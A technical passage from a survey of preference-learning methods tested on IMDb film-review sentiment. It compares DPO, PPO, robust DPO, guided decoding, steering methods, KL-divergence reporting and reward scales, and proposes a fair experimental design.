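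An eightfold saving would be valuable, but the baseline seems weak. In the 2022 experiments by Ramamurthy and colleagues, a reward classifier trained on 2,000 reviews worked about as well for PPO as one trained on 20,000. If 2,000 random preferences were not enough for this reward model, the problem may have been how the team trained it. Like the rDPO rewards, the 60% win rate is also reported without KL divergences.

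Das and colleagues also prove that random selection can fail badly. Their example has many ordinary prefixes and one unusual one, whose answer cannot be inferred from the others. With 10,000 prefixes and 500 labels, random selection misses the unusual prefix 95% of the time, and the reward model then gets it wrong. But they measure failure by the loss on the worst prefix, while the film-review benchmark reports an average over prefixes, which one failure in 10,000 would barely change.

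In *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, Han, Goyal and Ma asked the same question for DPO, where the pairs selected for comparison affect the policy directly. They used 175 comparisons, about 0.1% of the number in the DPO paper, so a few uninformative pairs matter much more.

Which pairs are informative depends on the label rule. Suppose that only the strength of the preference for positive text is unknown, and that the labeler follows Bradley–Terry. The statistical information in one label is then proportional to d² · p · (1−p), where d is the difference in reward and p the chance that the better text wins:

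| Reward difference d | Better text wins | Information |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.06 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.20 |
| 2.4 | 92% | 0.44 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 0.09 |

With a probabilistic labeler, the most informative pairs have a clear but not certain winner. Near-ties add little because their labels are almost random, as do very lopsided pairs, whose labels are predictable. With a deterministic labeler, there is no strength of preference to estimate, and near-ties show most precisely where one text overtakes another. A rule for selecting pairs that works with one kind of simulated labeler may therefore not work with the other, or with people.

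### When the labelers want different things

A single classifier represents only one set of preferences, but *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) simulates several groups that weigh sentiment and brevity differently. Its reward models share one representation of the text, and each group has its own weights on that representation. A small group can therefore benefit from a representation learned partly from larger groups' labels, and needs its own labels mainly to determine its weights.

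The methods that correct wrong labels can treat disagreement between such groups as labeling errors. Suppose that 60% of labelers care only about sentiment and 40% mainly want short reviews. Given a long, ecstatic review and a short, mildly positive one, 60% would choose the first. The labels for this pair would look the same if everyone cared only about sentiment and 40% of the labels were flipped. With ε set to 0.4, rDPO would treat the minority's labels as mistakes and train the policy as if everyone preferred the ecstatic review. Dr. DPO would also tend to discount the minority's labels.

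The two cases differ on other pairs. If a review is both shorter and more positive than its rival, the two groups agree, whereas random flips would still reverse 40% of the labels. To distinguish differences in taste from labelling errors, researchers need pairs that separate the two qualities or a record of who gave each label, and a simulation can provide both. It also gives the true reward for every group, so researchers can check whether a policy that does well on average does badly for a minority.

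With unlimited simulated labels, researchers can also measure a method's error over hundreds of repetitions or gradually raise the share of wrong labels. But people are inconsistent in more complicated ways than these simulations. They may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which no Bradley–Terry model can represent, and their choice between two reviews may depend on what they have just read. They also make more mistakes on close pairs, whereas Chowdhury and colleagues removed the closest pairs and flipped labels among the rest at a constant rate.

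Human labelers also often make the same errors. If instructions are unclear, many may misread them in the same way and so agree on the wrong label. The factor of 25 from the rDPO theory doesn't apply then, because the theory assumes that errors are independent and in the minority. A simulation could include shared errors, for example by training on a biased classifier's labels and scoring the result with a better classifier, but none of these film-review experiments did so.

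## Steering sentiment without retraining the language model

DPO and PPO change the language model's weights. Several groups have since used film reviews to test methods that leave the weights unchanged and intervene while the model generates text. Best-of-N also needs no retraining, but it can only choose among finished reviews, whereas the newer methods act at every token or every few tokens. Some adjust the probabilities of the next token, and others change the model's hidden states, the internal vectors from which it computes those probabilities.

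### The optimal policy, one token at a time

The formula for π* gives the probability of a whole review, but it also determines the best way to choose each token. Let s be the text so far and a a possible next token. Adding up π* over every review that begins with s and then a gives

π*(a|s) ∝ π_ref(a|s) · E[ exp(r/β) | s, a ]

where the average covers all the ways the reference model might finish the review. Anyone who knew this average for each token could sample from π* exactly, without changing a single weight.

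In *Q♯*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) train a second network as a guide. The guided policy writes the first part of a text, the frozen reference model finishes it, and the guide learns to predict the distribution of final rewards. This distribution stays the same throughout training, whereas PPO's value function has to track a changing policy. It also doesn't depend on β, so a single guide is enough to trace a whole reward-KL frontier.

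An older method, controlled decoding, uses the average reward after each token and ignores the spread, much as TDPO's derivation does. Zhou, Wang and colleagues illustrate the problem with a choice between two tokens. The first always leads to a reward of 0.1, while the second has a 5% chance of leading to a reward of 1 and otherwise leads to 0. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy raises the second token's probability relative to the first by a factor of about 400. Controlled decoding instead raises the first token's probability relative to the second by a factor of 1.6, because the first has a higher average reward. On grade-school mathematics problems, Q♯ raised the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter model from 69.1% to 78.4% at a divergence of 2.65 nats, while controlled decoding reached 77.8% at 6.39 nats.

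### PITA: a guide trained on preferences

Q♯ needs a reward for every finished text. Bobbili, Dinesha and colleagues (2025), in *PITA*, wanted a guide that needs only preferences. They compare each completion with a fixed rival, the greedy completion, which the reference model produces by always taking its most likely token. If P is the chance that completion y beats this rival, Bradley–Terry implies

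r(y) = r(greedy) + log( P/(1−P) )

The rival's reward is the same for every candidate token, so it cancels when the probabilities are rescaled to add up to one, as Z(x) does in DPO. This leaves

π*(a|s) ∝ π_ref(a|s) · E[ ( P/(1−P) )^(1/β) | s, a ]

In practice, the PITA guide learns one number per token, the average chance that a completion starting with that token will win, and uses this average in place of the full expectation. Like controlled decoding, it ignores how much completions vary around the average.

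For the film-review test, Bobbili and colleagues adapted a 2022 task from Ramamurthy and colleagues. The model received the first 60 tokens of a review and generated up to 60 more. The reward was the distilbert-imdb classifier's raw score (logit) for positive sentiment, which typically lies between −3 and 3, and the higher-scoring text in a comparison was always preferred. TinyLlama, a chat model with 1.1 billion parameters, was both the reference model and the starting point for the guide.

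The team compared PITA with two versions of Q♯. One learned from the classifier's scores, and the other, Q♯-HF, from a reward model that the team had fitted to preferences. The results are averages over one continuation for each of 5,000 test prompts:

| Method | What it learns from | Sentiment | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | – | −0.52 | – |
| Q♯-HF | Preferences, through a reward model | −0.44 | 5.22 |
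| PITA | Preferences | 0.01 | 7.27 |
| Q♯ | Classifier scores | 0.22 | 7.51 |

Q♯ performed best overall, and PITA performed best among the methods that used only preferences. PITA achieved 72% of Q♯'s improvement over the reference model at almost the same divergence, while Q♯-HF achieved 11% at a lower divergence. With 5,000 prompts, chance variation in the sampled texts is unlikely to explain the gap between Q♯ and PITA, but the table doesn't show how much the results would vary between training runs of the guides.

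All these scores are low given how far the policies diverge from the reference model. A divergence of 7.5 nats would allow a policy to keep only the most positive 1 in 1,800 of the reference model's continuations of each prompt. The long prompts make the task harder, because the classifier also scores the prompt's 60 tokens, which the policy can't change. In the paper's example, the prompt already contains criticism of the writing, direction and casting, and PITA's continuation includes "not a great film, but it's definitely a lot better than the original". Even so, an accurate Q♯ guide should reach the optimal frontier, and a mean of 0.22 suggests that this one was far from accurate.

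### What a preference leaves out

Q♯ and Q♯-HF use the same algorithm and differ only in where the reward comes from, so comparing them is in one way cleaner than comparing PPO-GT with DPO.

An example shows what scores can add. Suppose the greedy completion of a review scores 1.0 and the model is choosing between two words. After word A, 70% of completions score 1.2 and the rest score 0.8. After word B, half score 2.8 and half score 0.8.

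| Information available to the guide | Word A | Word B | Which word gains at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores: average of exp(r) | 3.0 | 9.3 | B, by a factor of 3.1 |
| Higher score always wins: win rate | 70% | 50% | A, by a factor of 2.3 |
| Bradley–Terry labels: win rate | 52% | 65% | B, by a factor of 1.7 |

With deterministic labels, the guide learns that A wins more often but not that B wins by a larger margin. Bradley–Terry labels would lead it to favor B, so the problem is the labeling rule, not the use of pairs. Deterministic labels also violate the assumption behind PITA's formula.

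Comparing every text only with the greedy completion loses further detail, because each label records only whether the text scored above or below it. A label carries one bit of information when the two outcomes are equally likely, but only 0.29 bits on average when the greedy completion beats 95% of the alternatives.

These losses don't explain why Q♯-HF barely improved on the reference model. In the 2019 mock task, PPO did nearly as well with a reward model fitted to deterministic labels as with the classifier. Bobbili and colleagues think their reward model learned poorly and say that matching the classifier would take much more preference data, but they don't state how many pairs they used for film reviews. Their mathematics results support this explanation, since Q♯-HF scored below the untouched reference model, and much lower still when its reward model had half the data. PITA's lead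 over Q♯-HF may therefore come more from Q♯-HF's weak reward model than from any general advantage of doing without one. The film-review test also left out DPO, which would have been the most informative comparison among methods that learn from preferences.

### Small models as guides for larger ones

A model trained with DPO already contains a guide. For an unfinished text s, the log-ratio between the ideal policy and its reference model satisfies

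β log ( π*(s|x)/π_ref(s|x) ) = β log E[ exp(r/β) | s ] − β log Z(x)

Q♯ learns the average on the right from rewards. In *Weak-to-Strong Search*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024) tuned the smallest GPT-2 with DPO and used its log-ratios to steer larger models, from GPT-2-large to Llama 3 8B. They sampled preference labels from a Bradley–Terry model, using the distilbert-imdb classifier's log-odds as the reward.

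The search keeps four partial reviews at a time. The large model writes four different five-token extensions of each, and the search keeps the four extensions with the highest log-ratio. Because the small models only score text, they can guide a large model that divides words into different tokens. An older method, emulated fine-tuning, multiplies the large model's token probabilities by a power of the small models' ratio, so all the models must share a vocabulary.

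On film reviews, emulated fine-tuning beat the search where both could run, and the search beat Best-of-16 with the same scoring rule. Zhou, Liu and colleagues suggest that changing sentiment mostly requires small changes of wording, such as "love" for "hate", which a method that works on single tokens can make easily. Consistent with this, the search worked best for sentiment with short chunks and a single surviving text, while summarization benefited from keeping several candidates.

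The paper reports no KL divergences for these runs, and differences in divergence could explain much of the ranking. The winning version of emulated fine-tuning raised the small models' ratio to the fourth power, the strongest of the five settings tried. The search and Best-of-16 both handle 16 candidates, but the search chooses repeatedly. If it keeps one of 16 candidates after every five tokens, each choice adds at most 1.84 nats of divergence. The ten choices in a 50-token continuation can therefore add as much as 18.4 nats, compared with at most 1.84 for Best-of-16. Shorter chunks allow more divergence, so they could raise the reward without improving the frontier.

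Zhou, Liu and colleagues also trained two larger models with PPO, using the same log-ratios as rewards. Giving the reward every few tokens made training faster and produced higher classifier scores than giving the same total at the end. This supports the view that PPO struggles on this task partly because a single final score provides little information about which words contributed to it.

### Changing the hidden states of four attention heads

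*Direct Hidden-State Alignment* adds a learned vector to the output of a few attention heads in GPT-2 and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. Each layer has several attention heads, which gather information from earlier tokens and add their results to a running vector.

The team chose the heads by switching off one component at a time and measuring how the sentiment of the generated text changed on 300 prompts. They first tested whole attention layers, kept the four with the highest effects and the four with the lowest, and then tested all 160 heads in those eight layers. They picked the heads whose effect was most reliably large.

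The film review experiments found little sign of the conflict that motivates the paper, in which some components support a preference while others work against it. The 95% confidence interval for the average effect was entirely above zero for 52 of the 160 heads and entirely below zero for none. About four would be entirely above zero by chance. The main sentiment comparison therefore used only the four most supportive heads, with 64 learned numbers each, or 256 in total.

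The team trained the vectors on 1,024 preference pairs with a DPO-style loss, applied to the average log-probability per token. At generation time, they multiplied the vectors by a strength between 0.1 and 1, so a single training run produced a whole curve. The comparison used GPT-2-large, 2,048 prompts of two to eight tokens, and the siebert classifier, with rewards from −1 to 1.

A publicly released DPO checkpoint reached a reward of 0.86 at 0.0183 nats per token. The hidden-state method reached the same reward at about 0.0166 nats per token (estimated by interpolation), or 9% less. Two other methods that alter hidden states, BiPO and LoReFT, did not reach this reward at any setting tried.

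A lead of 9% over one checkpoint is weak evidence about DPO's frontier. The checkpoint's training data may differ from the pairs used for the vectors, and DPO with another β might have landed above the curve. The comparison also has no error bars for repeated training. Both policies had room to improve. A reward of 0.86 corresponds to an average positive probability of 93%. Multiplying the per-token KL by the average review lengths gives roughly 4.2 and 3.5 nats for the two policies, far more than Best-of-4 would need for a similar result if half of the reference model's reviews were positive.

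Adding the vectors to the DPO checkpoint at strength 0.4 raised its reward to 0.94 but also raised the divergence to 0.028 nats per token, so this is not clearly a better trade-off. The method of choosing heads did not transfer to the larger 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. In that model, one of three random selections of heads changed sentiment greatly, while the heads chosen by switching components off had a weaker effect.

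### Divergence and cost compared with fine-tuning

KL divergence has the same meaning for a steered model as for a fine-tuned one if the steered model assigns a definite probability to each token, as PITA, Q♯, emulated fine-tuning and the hidden-state method do. A search does not assign such probabilities, because the chance of producing a given text depends on all the candidates that might have scored higher, so researchers have to use a bound like the one above.

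The published figures still can't be compared directly. Bobbili and colleagues call their divergence token-level, but 7 nats per token would mean almost complete departure from the reference model, so the values are probably totals over a continuation. Zhou, Liu and colleagues also used different starting points. They steered general models with a prompt introducing a film review, whereas the models they tuned directly had first been trained on reviews. Part of any gap between the two would come from that extra training.

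The cost of generation varies even more:

| Method | Extra work during generation |
|---|---|
| DPO or PPO | None |
| Hidden-state vectors | Four small additions per token |
| PITA and Q♯ on film reviews | A guide as large as the reference model |
| Weak-to-strong search | 16 candidates, each scored by two small models |

In the film-review test, PITA's guide at least doubles the computation per token. The overhead would be proportionally smaller with a large reference model, and in Q♯'s mathematics experiments, a 1-billion-parameter guide improved a 70-billion-parameter model. Steering is most attractive when one guide can serve several large models or when the weights are unavailable. For a single small model that will write many reviews, fine-tuning is likely to require less computation.

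The hidden-state method adds almost no computation at run time because, in this version, it is close to fine-tuning. Adding a fixed vector to a head's output at every position has exactly the same effect as changing a constant term in the layer's output, and GPT-2 already has such a term among its weights. DPO adjusts that term along with 774 million other parameters. So wherever the method's 256 numbers did better than the DPO checkpoint, the checkpoint fell short because of its training, as PPO-GT did in 2023.

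## How design choices affect the result

The DPO checkpoint in the hidden-state comparison came from one training run, with one classifier, one starting model and one set of preference pairs. Every point on a sentiment frontier depends on such choices, which vary widely between experiments. In the table, "total" means the KL divergence is summed over the whole continuation.

| Experiment | Classifier | Reward scale | Base model | Prefix | Preference pairs | KL measure | PPO baseline |
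|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mock task, 2019 | Trained on Amazon reviews | Log-odds | GPT-2, 124M | 32–64 tokens | 20,000–60,000 four-way choices | Total | Own code |
| RL4LMs, 2022 | DistilBERT | Probability | Smallest GPT-2 | Up to 64 tokens | None | Target only | Own library |
| DPO, 2023 | siebert | Probability | GPT-2-large | 2–8 tokens | 150,000 | Total | Tuned, and off the shelf |
| ODPO, 2024 | distilbert-imdb | 0 to 2, with a jump | GPT-2-large | Review openings | 5,000–10,000 | Total | None |
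| vBoN, 2024 | DistilBERT | Probability | Small GPT-2 | 2–8 tokens | 60,000 or 75,000 | Total | trlx defaults |
| Robust DPO, 2024 | siebert | Probability | GPT-2-large | 20 tokens | 10,000 | None | Learned reward |
| Guided decoding, 2025 | distilbert-imdb | Raw score | TinyLlama | 60 tokens | Not stated | Probably total | None |
| Pair selection, 2026 | siebert | Classifier score | GPT-2-large | Review openings | 175 | Total | None |
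| Hidden-state vectors, 2026 | siebert | −1 to 1 | GPT-2-large | 2–8 tokens | 1,024 | Average per token | None |

No two rows match in every column. Even among the experiments that use GPT-2-large and the siebert classifier, the largest set of pairs is more than 800 times the size of the smallest.

### The reviews and the two main classifiers

Andrew Maas and colleagues released the IMDb dataset in 2011. It has 50,000 labeled film reviews, half positive and half negative, split equally between training and testing. The labels come from the reviewers' own star ratings, and the labeled set excludes reviews with middling ratings. A classifier trained only on these reviews therefore has few examples of lukewarm opinions to learn from, although a language model can easily produce them.

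Most of the later experiments take their reward from one of two public classifiers. The siebert classifier is a version of RoBERTa-large (about 355 million parameters) trained on reviews, tweets and other English text. The other, distilbert-imdb, is a version of DistilBERT (about 66 million parameters) trained on IMDb reviews.

Researchers disagree about whether the smaller classifier is accurate enough to serve as ground truth. Rafailov and colleagues rejected the default classifier, probably distilbert-imdb, as somewhat inaccurate. A year later, Amini and colleagues chose distilbert-imdb for their ODPO experiment and described it as state of the art.

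The smaller classifier was also trained on the same collection of reviews as the language models it scores. If a popular actor's name appears mostly in positive reviews, the classifier may learn to associate the name with positive sentiment, and the language model may learn to use it fluently. A policy can then raise its score by mentioning the actor, regardless of what else it writes about the film.

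Even a classifier that is highly accurate on human-written reviews may misjudge the policy's outputs. Training shifts those outputs toward texts the classifier scores highly, including ones it scores highly by mistake.

### One classifier as labeler and judge

The experiment can't reveal the classifier's mistakes, because the same classifier produces both the preference labels and the final scores. If it rates a sarcastic review as 98% likely to be positive, the experimenters' code marks that review as preferred, training makes similar reviews more common, and the evaluation counts them as successes.

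The damage from scoring errors depends on how highly the misjudged texts score. The optimal policy keeps equally scored texts in the same proportions as the reference model. If 49% of the reference model's outputs are truly positive and another 1% are negative texts with the same high score, a policy that discards everything else will produce 2% misjudged texts. This is a small problem, but a larger one arises when some odd kind of text scores higher than any sensible review.

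For example, suppose that half of the reference model's outputs are ordinary positive reviews with log-odds of 5, and that one output in 10,000 is a string of superlatives with log-odds of 9. The rest are clearly negative. The optimal policy would then write the string of superlatives this often:

| Reward | β | Share of odd texts |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | 1 | 1% |
| Log-odds | 0.5 | 37% |
| Log-odds | 0.25 | 99.9% |
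| Probability | 0.01 | 0.04% |

The two scores are 0.993 and 0.9999 as probabilities, so the odd text has almost no advantage. A bounded reward protects against this kind of failure even when the KL penalty is weak. The 2019 policy that produced gibberish for every excerpt had been trained on log-odds with no KL penalty.

PPO-GT is more exposed to the classifier's errors than DPO. It receives a score for everything it writes, including text that the reference model would hardly ever produce, so it can happen upon text that the classifier scores too highly and then produce more of it. DPO's preference pairs contain only text that the reference model wrote. Any errors that PPO-GT exploited in the 2023 experiment would have raised its measured reward, yet DPO's frontier was still higher. A more reliable classifier could therefore have widened DPO's lead, unless DPO's policy had also drifted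 into text that the original classifier scored wrongly.

In the 2022 experiments, PPO without a KL limit scored higher on sentiment but produced more repetitive text. The researchers also scored some policies with a second classifier, but both classifiers were trained on IMDb, so they may have shared many errors. Human evaluation is a stricter test. In the 2019 experiments, people preferred text from the model trained on human feedback over text from the model trained on a classifier 77% of the time.

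Outside sentiment, the DPO paper shows that a small change in the judge's instructions can reverse the ranking of two methods. Rafailov and colleagues had GPT-4 compare summaries by DPO and PPO. DPO won 47% of the time when the prompt asked only which summary covered the important points better, and 54% when the prompt also asked for concision. Human judges preferred DPO's summaries 58% of the time. The team had noticed that GPT-4, given the simpler prompt, chose longer and more repetitive summaries than people did.

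The same check would take little work for film reviews. Researchers could save the texts used to compute each point and score them again with a classifier trained on different data. If one method's lead disappeared under the second classifier, the lead would probably have come from errors in the first.

### Prefix length and the cost of positive text

The length of the prefix changes how much divergence the task requires. Most reviews can still turn out positive or negative after two to eight tokens, but the reviewer's opinion is often clear after 60.

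Take two sets of prefixes for which the reference model writes positive reviews half the time overall. In the first set, every prefix has a 50% chance of a positive continuation. In the second, half of the prefixes have a 95% chance and the other half a 5% chance. A policy that writes only positive reviews needs at least −ln p nats for each prefix, where p is the chance of a positive continuation. The average minimum is 0.69 nats for the first set and 1.52 for the second:

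(−ln 0.95 − ln 0.05)/2 = (0.05 + 3.00)/2 = 1.52

A policy of the same quality therefore has more than twice the divergence with the second set. Papers are most likely to report the reference model's average positive rate, which would not show this difference.

A long, hostile prefix also lowers the highest score a policy can reach if the classifier scores the prefix along with the continuation. Experiments with long prefixes should report how much of the score range the policy can reach, for example by sampling many continuations of each prefix and averaging the best scores across prefixes.

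### How the reward scale changes the target

The classifier's output for a review can become a reward in several ways. Amini and colleagues used an unusual scale for ODPO. If the classifier considers a review negative, its reward is 1 minus the probability that it is negative, which is the same as the probability that it is positive. If the classifier considers it positive, the reward is 1 plus that probability. The reward therefore jumps from 0.5 to 1.5 at the boundary between the two classes:

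| Probability of being positive | Log-odds | Scale with a jump |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −4.60 | 0.01 |
| 0.45 | −0.20 | 0.45 |
| 0.55 | 0.20 | 1.55 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 1.99 |
| 0.9999 | 9.21 | 1.9999 |

All three scales give the same deterministic preference labels, but their optimal policies differ. Suppose that the reference model writes these five kinds of review equally often, and that each policy may diverge from it by 0.5 nats. The optimal policy for each scale then has the following mix of reviews, listed from the most negative to the most positive:

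| Scale being optimized | 0.01 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.9999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 1% | 5% | 7% | 42% | 44% |
| Log-odds | 3% | 7% | 8% | 21% | 61% |
| Scale with a jump | 1% | 1% | 16% | 41% | 42% |

The log-odds policy pursues the most enthusiastic reviews and tolerates more hostile ones. The policy for the scale with a jump avoids anything just below the boundary, but it is content with reviews just above it. Each policy gets the highest average on its own scale:

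| Policy | Average probability | Average log-odds | Average on the scale with a jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.60 | 1.84 | 1.20 |
| Optimal for probability | 0.93 | 5.99 | 1.87 |
| Optimal for log-odds | 0.90 | 6.51 | 1.80 |
| Optimal for the scale with a jump | 0.91 | 5.71 | 1.89 |

Each of the three policies is optimal for its own objective at the same divergence, but plotting any one average would make the other two look worse than they are. This matters when a paper trains PPO on one reward scale and plots another. The choice between average reward and win rate doesn't cause this problem, since all the figures in the last table are averages.

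In the ODPO experiment, the jump in score at a probability of 0.5 affected training but not the plotted reward, which was the average probability of positive sentiment. ODPO gives each pair a starting weight of d/(1+d), where d is the difference in score. Two reviews with probabilities of 0.49 and 0.51 differ by 1.02 on the scale with the jump, so their weight is 0.50. On the probability scale, they would differ by 0.02 and have a weight of 0.02. Reviews with probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99 get a weight of only 0.32 on either scale, although they differ much more clearly in sentiment. ODPO therefore doesn't give near-ties a low weight when they fall on opposite sides of 0.5. Amini and colleagues tested different functions of the score difference, but a run with plain probabilities as the score would have shown how much the jump contributed.

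Changing the units of the reward is harmless as long as readers notice the change. Converting a probability p to 2p − 1 gives a scale from −1 to 1 and leaves the frontier's shape unchanged. However, it changes the meaning of β, since a β of 0.1 on the new scale has the same effect as 0.05 on the old one. Neither rewards nor values of β can therefore be compared directly between papers that use different reward scales.

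### Four ways to report the divergence

The RLHF objective contains the divergence over whole texts. Because a language model writes one token at a time, this total can be split into steps:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = E[ Σ_t KL( π(·|x,y_<t) ‖ π_ref(·|x,y_<t) ) ]

Here y_<t is the text before token t, and the average is over texts the policy generates. Rafailov and colleagues report the sum on the right. To compute it, they compare the two models' probabilities for every token in the vocabulary at each position, then add up the results.

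Han and colleagues instead add up the log-ratios of the tokens that the policy actually chose:

Σ_t log [ π(y_t|x,y_<t) / π_ref(y_t|x,y_<t) ]

They describe using the log-ratio as the 2023 protocol, although a footnote in the DPO paper specifies the sum of per-step divergences. The two measures have the same average, so the mismatch doesn't bias the comparison, but the log-ratio is noisier.

Suppose that at 50 independent points in a review, the policy picks a positive word 80% of the time and the reference model 50% of the time. The divergence is 0.193 nats at each point, so the total is 9.6 nats. Summing the divergences gives this total for every review, but the log-ratio varies because it adds 0.47 for each positive word and subtracts 0.92 for each other word. Its standard deviation across reviews is 3.9 nats. Averaging over 512 reviews gives a standard error of 0.17 nats, which is acceptable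 on a plot that extends to 10 nats. The noise matters more when the policy is close to the reference model. If the true divergence is 0.01 nats, 100 reviews give a standard error of about 0.014 nats, so the estimate can easily be negative.

Both measures require texts sampled from the policy itself, at the same temperature used in the calculation. In the last example, sampling at a temperature of 0.7 makes the policy pick the positive word 88% of the time. If the code still calculates the log-ratio from the probabilities at a temperature of 1, each point appears to contribute 0.30 nats instead of 0.19.

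A third way to report the divergence is to divide the total by the number of tokens. This looks like a simple conversion, but the effect of length depends on how the policy changed. Compare a policy that shifts its word choices slightly throughout the review, at 0.1 nats per token, with one that only makes sure to start on a positive note, at a total cost of 0.69 nats:

| Length in tokens | Steady shift, total | Steady shift, per token | Positive start, total | Positive start, per token |
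|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 2.4 | 0.1 | 0.69 | 0.029 |
| 48 | 4.8 | 0.1 | 0.69 | 0.014 |
| 256 | 25.6 | 0.1 | 0.69 | 0.003 |
| 512 | 51.2 | 0.1 | 0.69 | 0.001 |

These lengths cover the range in the experiments, from 24 tokens in the 2019 mock task to a limit of 512 for EXO. A longer limit makes the first policy's total look worse and the second policy's per-token average look better, although neither policy behaves differently. Training can also change review length, so a paper should report each policy's average length next to its divergence.

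The fourth measure is the forward KL from the reference model to the policy, which averages over the reference model's texts. If the reference model writes positive reviews half the time and the policy writes them 99% of the time, the reverse KL is 0.64 nats and the forward KL is 1.61. If the policy writes them 99.99% of the time, the reverse KL rises only to 0.69, but the forward KL rises to 3.91. The forward KL is infinite if the policy never writes a negative review. Papers also differ in which direction they call forward, so readers should check the formula.

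KL values from two experiments are comparable only if both experiments use the same reference model, prefixes, length limit, sampling temperature and KL direction, and both report either total or average KL. Otherwise, copying one paper's curve onto another's plot can reverse the ranking of two methods.

### Which settings the researchers tried

The β values tested determine which parts of DPO's frontier are visible. Amini and colleagues found that results varied considerably between β = 0 and β = 1 but clustered closely between 1 and 5, so they placed ten of their 14 values at or below 1. The 2023 sweep tested no values between 0.1 and 1, where Amini and colleagues saw much of the variation. Its mid-training checkpoints only partly fill this gap, because a half-trained policy at β = 0.1 may not match a fully trained one at β = 0.5.

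The steep rise in ODPO's KL divergence with larger datasets could come from the extra data or from longer training. If the number of passes over the data stayed the same, training on 10,000 pairs took a third more updates than training on 7,500, so the experiment can't separate the two effects.

The effect of the learning rate also depends on the amount of data. The DPO paper's default settings use batches of 64 pairs and raise the learning rate gradually over the first 150 updates. One pass over 150,000 pairs takes about 2,300 updates, so the warm-up ends early. With the 175 pairs that Han and colleagues used, a pass would take three updates and the warm-up would last 50 passes. They instead used batches of 32, a higher learning rate and a warm-up proportional to the length of training. This made their experiment less faithful to the 2023 setup, but the original settings would have worked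 poorly with so little data.

Studies differ in which steps they repeat across runs. The ODPO seeds changed only the final sampling. For each repetition, Han and colleagues drew new prompts, generated new responses, selected new pairs and trained again from the same reference model. They did this 30 times in one experiment and 80 in the other. If each repetition covered all seven values of β for both selection rules, that makes 420 and 1,120 training runs. This was feasible because a DPO run took between a few minutes and about an hour on a modern graphics processor.

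The error bars in these experiments show the standard error, which measures the uncertainty of the average. Single runs vary more, by a factor of √30 (about 5.5) in the first experiment and √80 (about 8.9) in the second. A method can therefore be reliably better on average but still often lose in a comparison of single runs. Most papers on this task train each setting once or a few times, so small differences between their methods may not replicate.

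PPO has more settings to tune than DPO. It needs a KL target or penalty, a learning rate, a batch size, a clipping range, a weight for the value function's loss, a number of passes over each batch, a discount factor and a rule for normalizing rewards. Trying three plausible values for each of these eight settings gives 6,561 combinations. For DPO, three values each for β, the learning rate, the batch size and the length of training give 81. Giving both methods the same number of tuning trials is fair when the budget is limited, but it does not ensure that they are equally well tuned.

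Results from default settings, as in the vBoN experiment, are an even weaker basis for a claim about PPO as an algorithm. They show what a user gets without further effort rather than how close PPO can come to the optimal frontier.

### Different tasks called IMDb

IMDb experiments can use tasks other than continuing a review positively. In *Convex Optimization for Alignment and Preference Learning on a Single GPU*, Feng and Pilanci (2026) use the dataset to be consistent with the DPO paper, but their prompt is only the word "negative" or "positive". The model has to produce text that fits the requested sentiment, so a scathing review can fully succeed when the prompt is "negative".

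COALA leaves the language model frozen and trains a small network on the model's internal features to predict which of two responses is better. The IMDb part of the data has 25,000 preference pairs, 22,500 of them for training. With Llama 3.1 8B, COALA won 25.7% of comparisons with GPT-4 and DPO won 20.2%, as judged by GPT-4o and averaged over three runs. In a survey with 107 participants, COALA's win rate on IMDb was 42.7% and DPO's was 24.8%.

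These results can't confirm or contradict the 2023 frontier because they use a different prompt, a different definition of success and a judge that compares each output with GPT-4's output. COALA's trained network also assigns probabilities to the outcomes of comparisons, not to texts, so it does not directly give the KL divergence plotted in the other experiments. A survey that grouped all results labeled "DPO on IMDb" would mix two different tasks.

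### A fair comparison of DPO and PPO

A new comparison could avoid most of these problems with the following design:

1. Fine-tune GPT-2-large once on IMDb and publish the checkpoint. Start every run from it, with the same prefixes of two to eight tokens, the same length limit and a sampling temperature of 1.
2. Use siebert's probability as the reward for labeling, PPO-GT and the main plot. Generate one set of preference pairs, publish the scores with it, and state whether the higher score always wins.
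3. Train DPO and ordinary PPO on those pairs, and PPO-GT on the classifier's scores. Count all the classifier calls that each method uses.
4. Give each method the same number of tuning trials on separate validation prefixes, and show how its best result improved from trial to trial. Then run PPO-GT again with a much larger budget.
5. Cover the same range of divergences with at least eight values of β or of the KL target. Plot only final policies, and choose the stopping rule before looking at the test results.
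6. Repeat every setting with at least five training seeds, and generate new preference pairs for each.
7. Report the total reverse KL as a sum of per-token divergences over the policy's own texts, together with the average length.
8. Score the same texts with a second classifier trained on other data, measure repetition, and have people read a random sample from each method at matched divergences.
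9. Add the Best-of-N curve and, up to about 3 nats, an estimate of the highest achievable reward.

With three methods, eight settings and five seeds, the main plot needs 120 training runs, not counting the tuning trials. Giving PPO-GT the larger budget in the fourth step would help most to explain the 2023 result. If PPO-GT then reached the estimated ceiling, its earlier shortfall came from tuning or short training. If it stayed below DPO after its reward had stopped improving, that would greatly strengthen the case for a deeper weakness in PPO on this task.

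## Whether the sentiment result holds on other tasks

Film reviews are an easy setting for preference learning. A classifier supplies the true reward, a few thousand labels are enough to learn it, and the starting model already writes positive reviews about half the time. In the original DPO paper, DPO also beat PPO on summarization and matched a stand-in for PPO on dialogue. Most later comparisons, however, favored PPO or other methods that train on the policy's current output.

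### Summaries and dialogue, 2023

For summarization, Rafailov and colleagues trained GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, on human preferences between summaries of Reddit posts (the TL;DR dataset). GPT-4 compared each model's summaries with human-written ones. With the sampling temperature at 0, PPO's best setting, DPO won about 61% of these comparisons and PPO 57%. PPO was also more sensitive to temperature, and at high settings it could do as badly as the base model.

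In the human study, 58% of judgments also favored DPO's summaries over PPO's. If the study's 272 responses were independent, the 95% confidence interval is about 52% to 64%, so DPO's lead is probably real but could be small.

The team also tested both models on news articles, which neither had trained on. DPO's summaries beat the human-written ones 36% of the time and PPO's 26%. At a slightly higher temperature, the figures were 31% and 23%. PPO had also trained on extra unlabeled Reddit posts, which gave it no visible advantage here.

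These results include win rates but not KL divergences, so they can't show which method came closer to the optimum of the shared objective. DPO may simply have moved further from the starting model.

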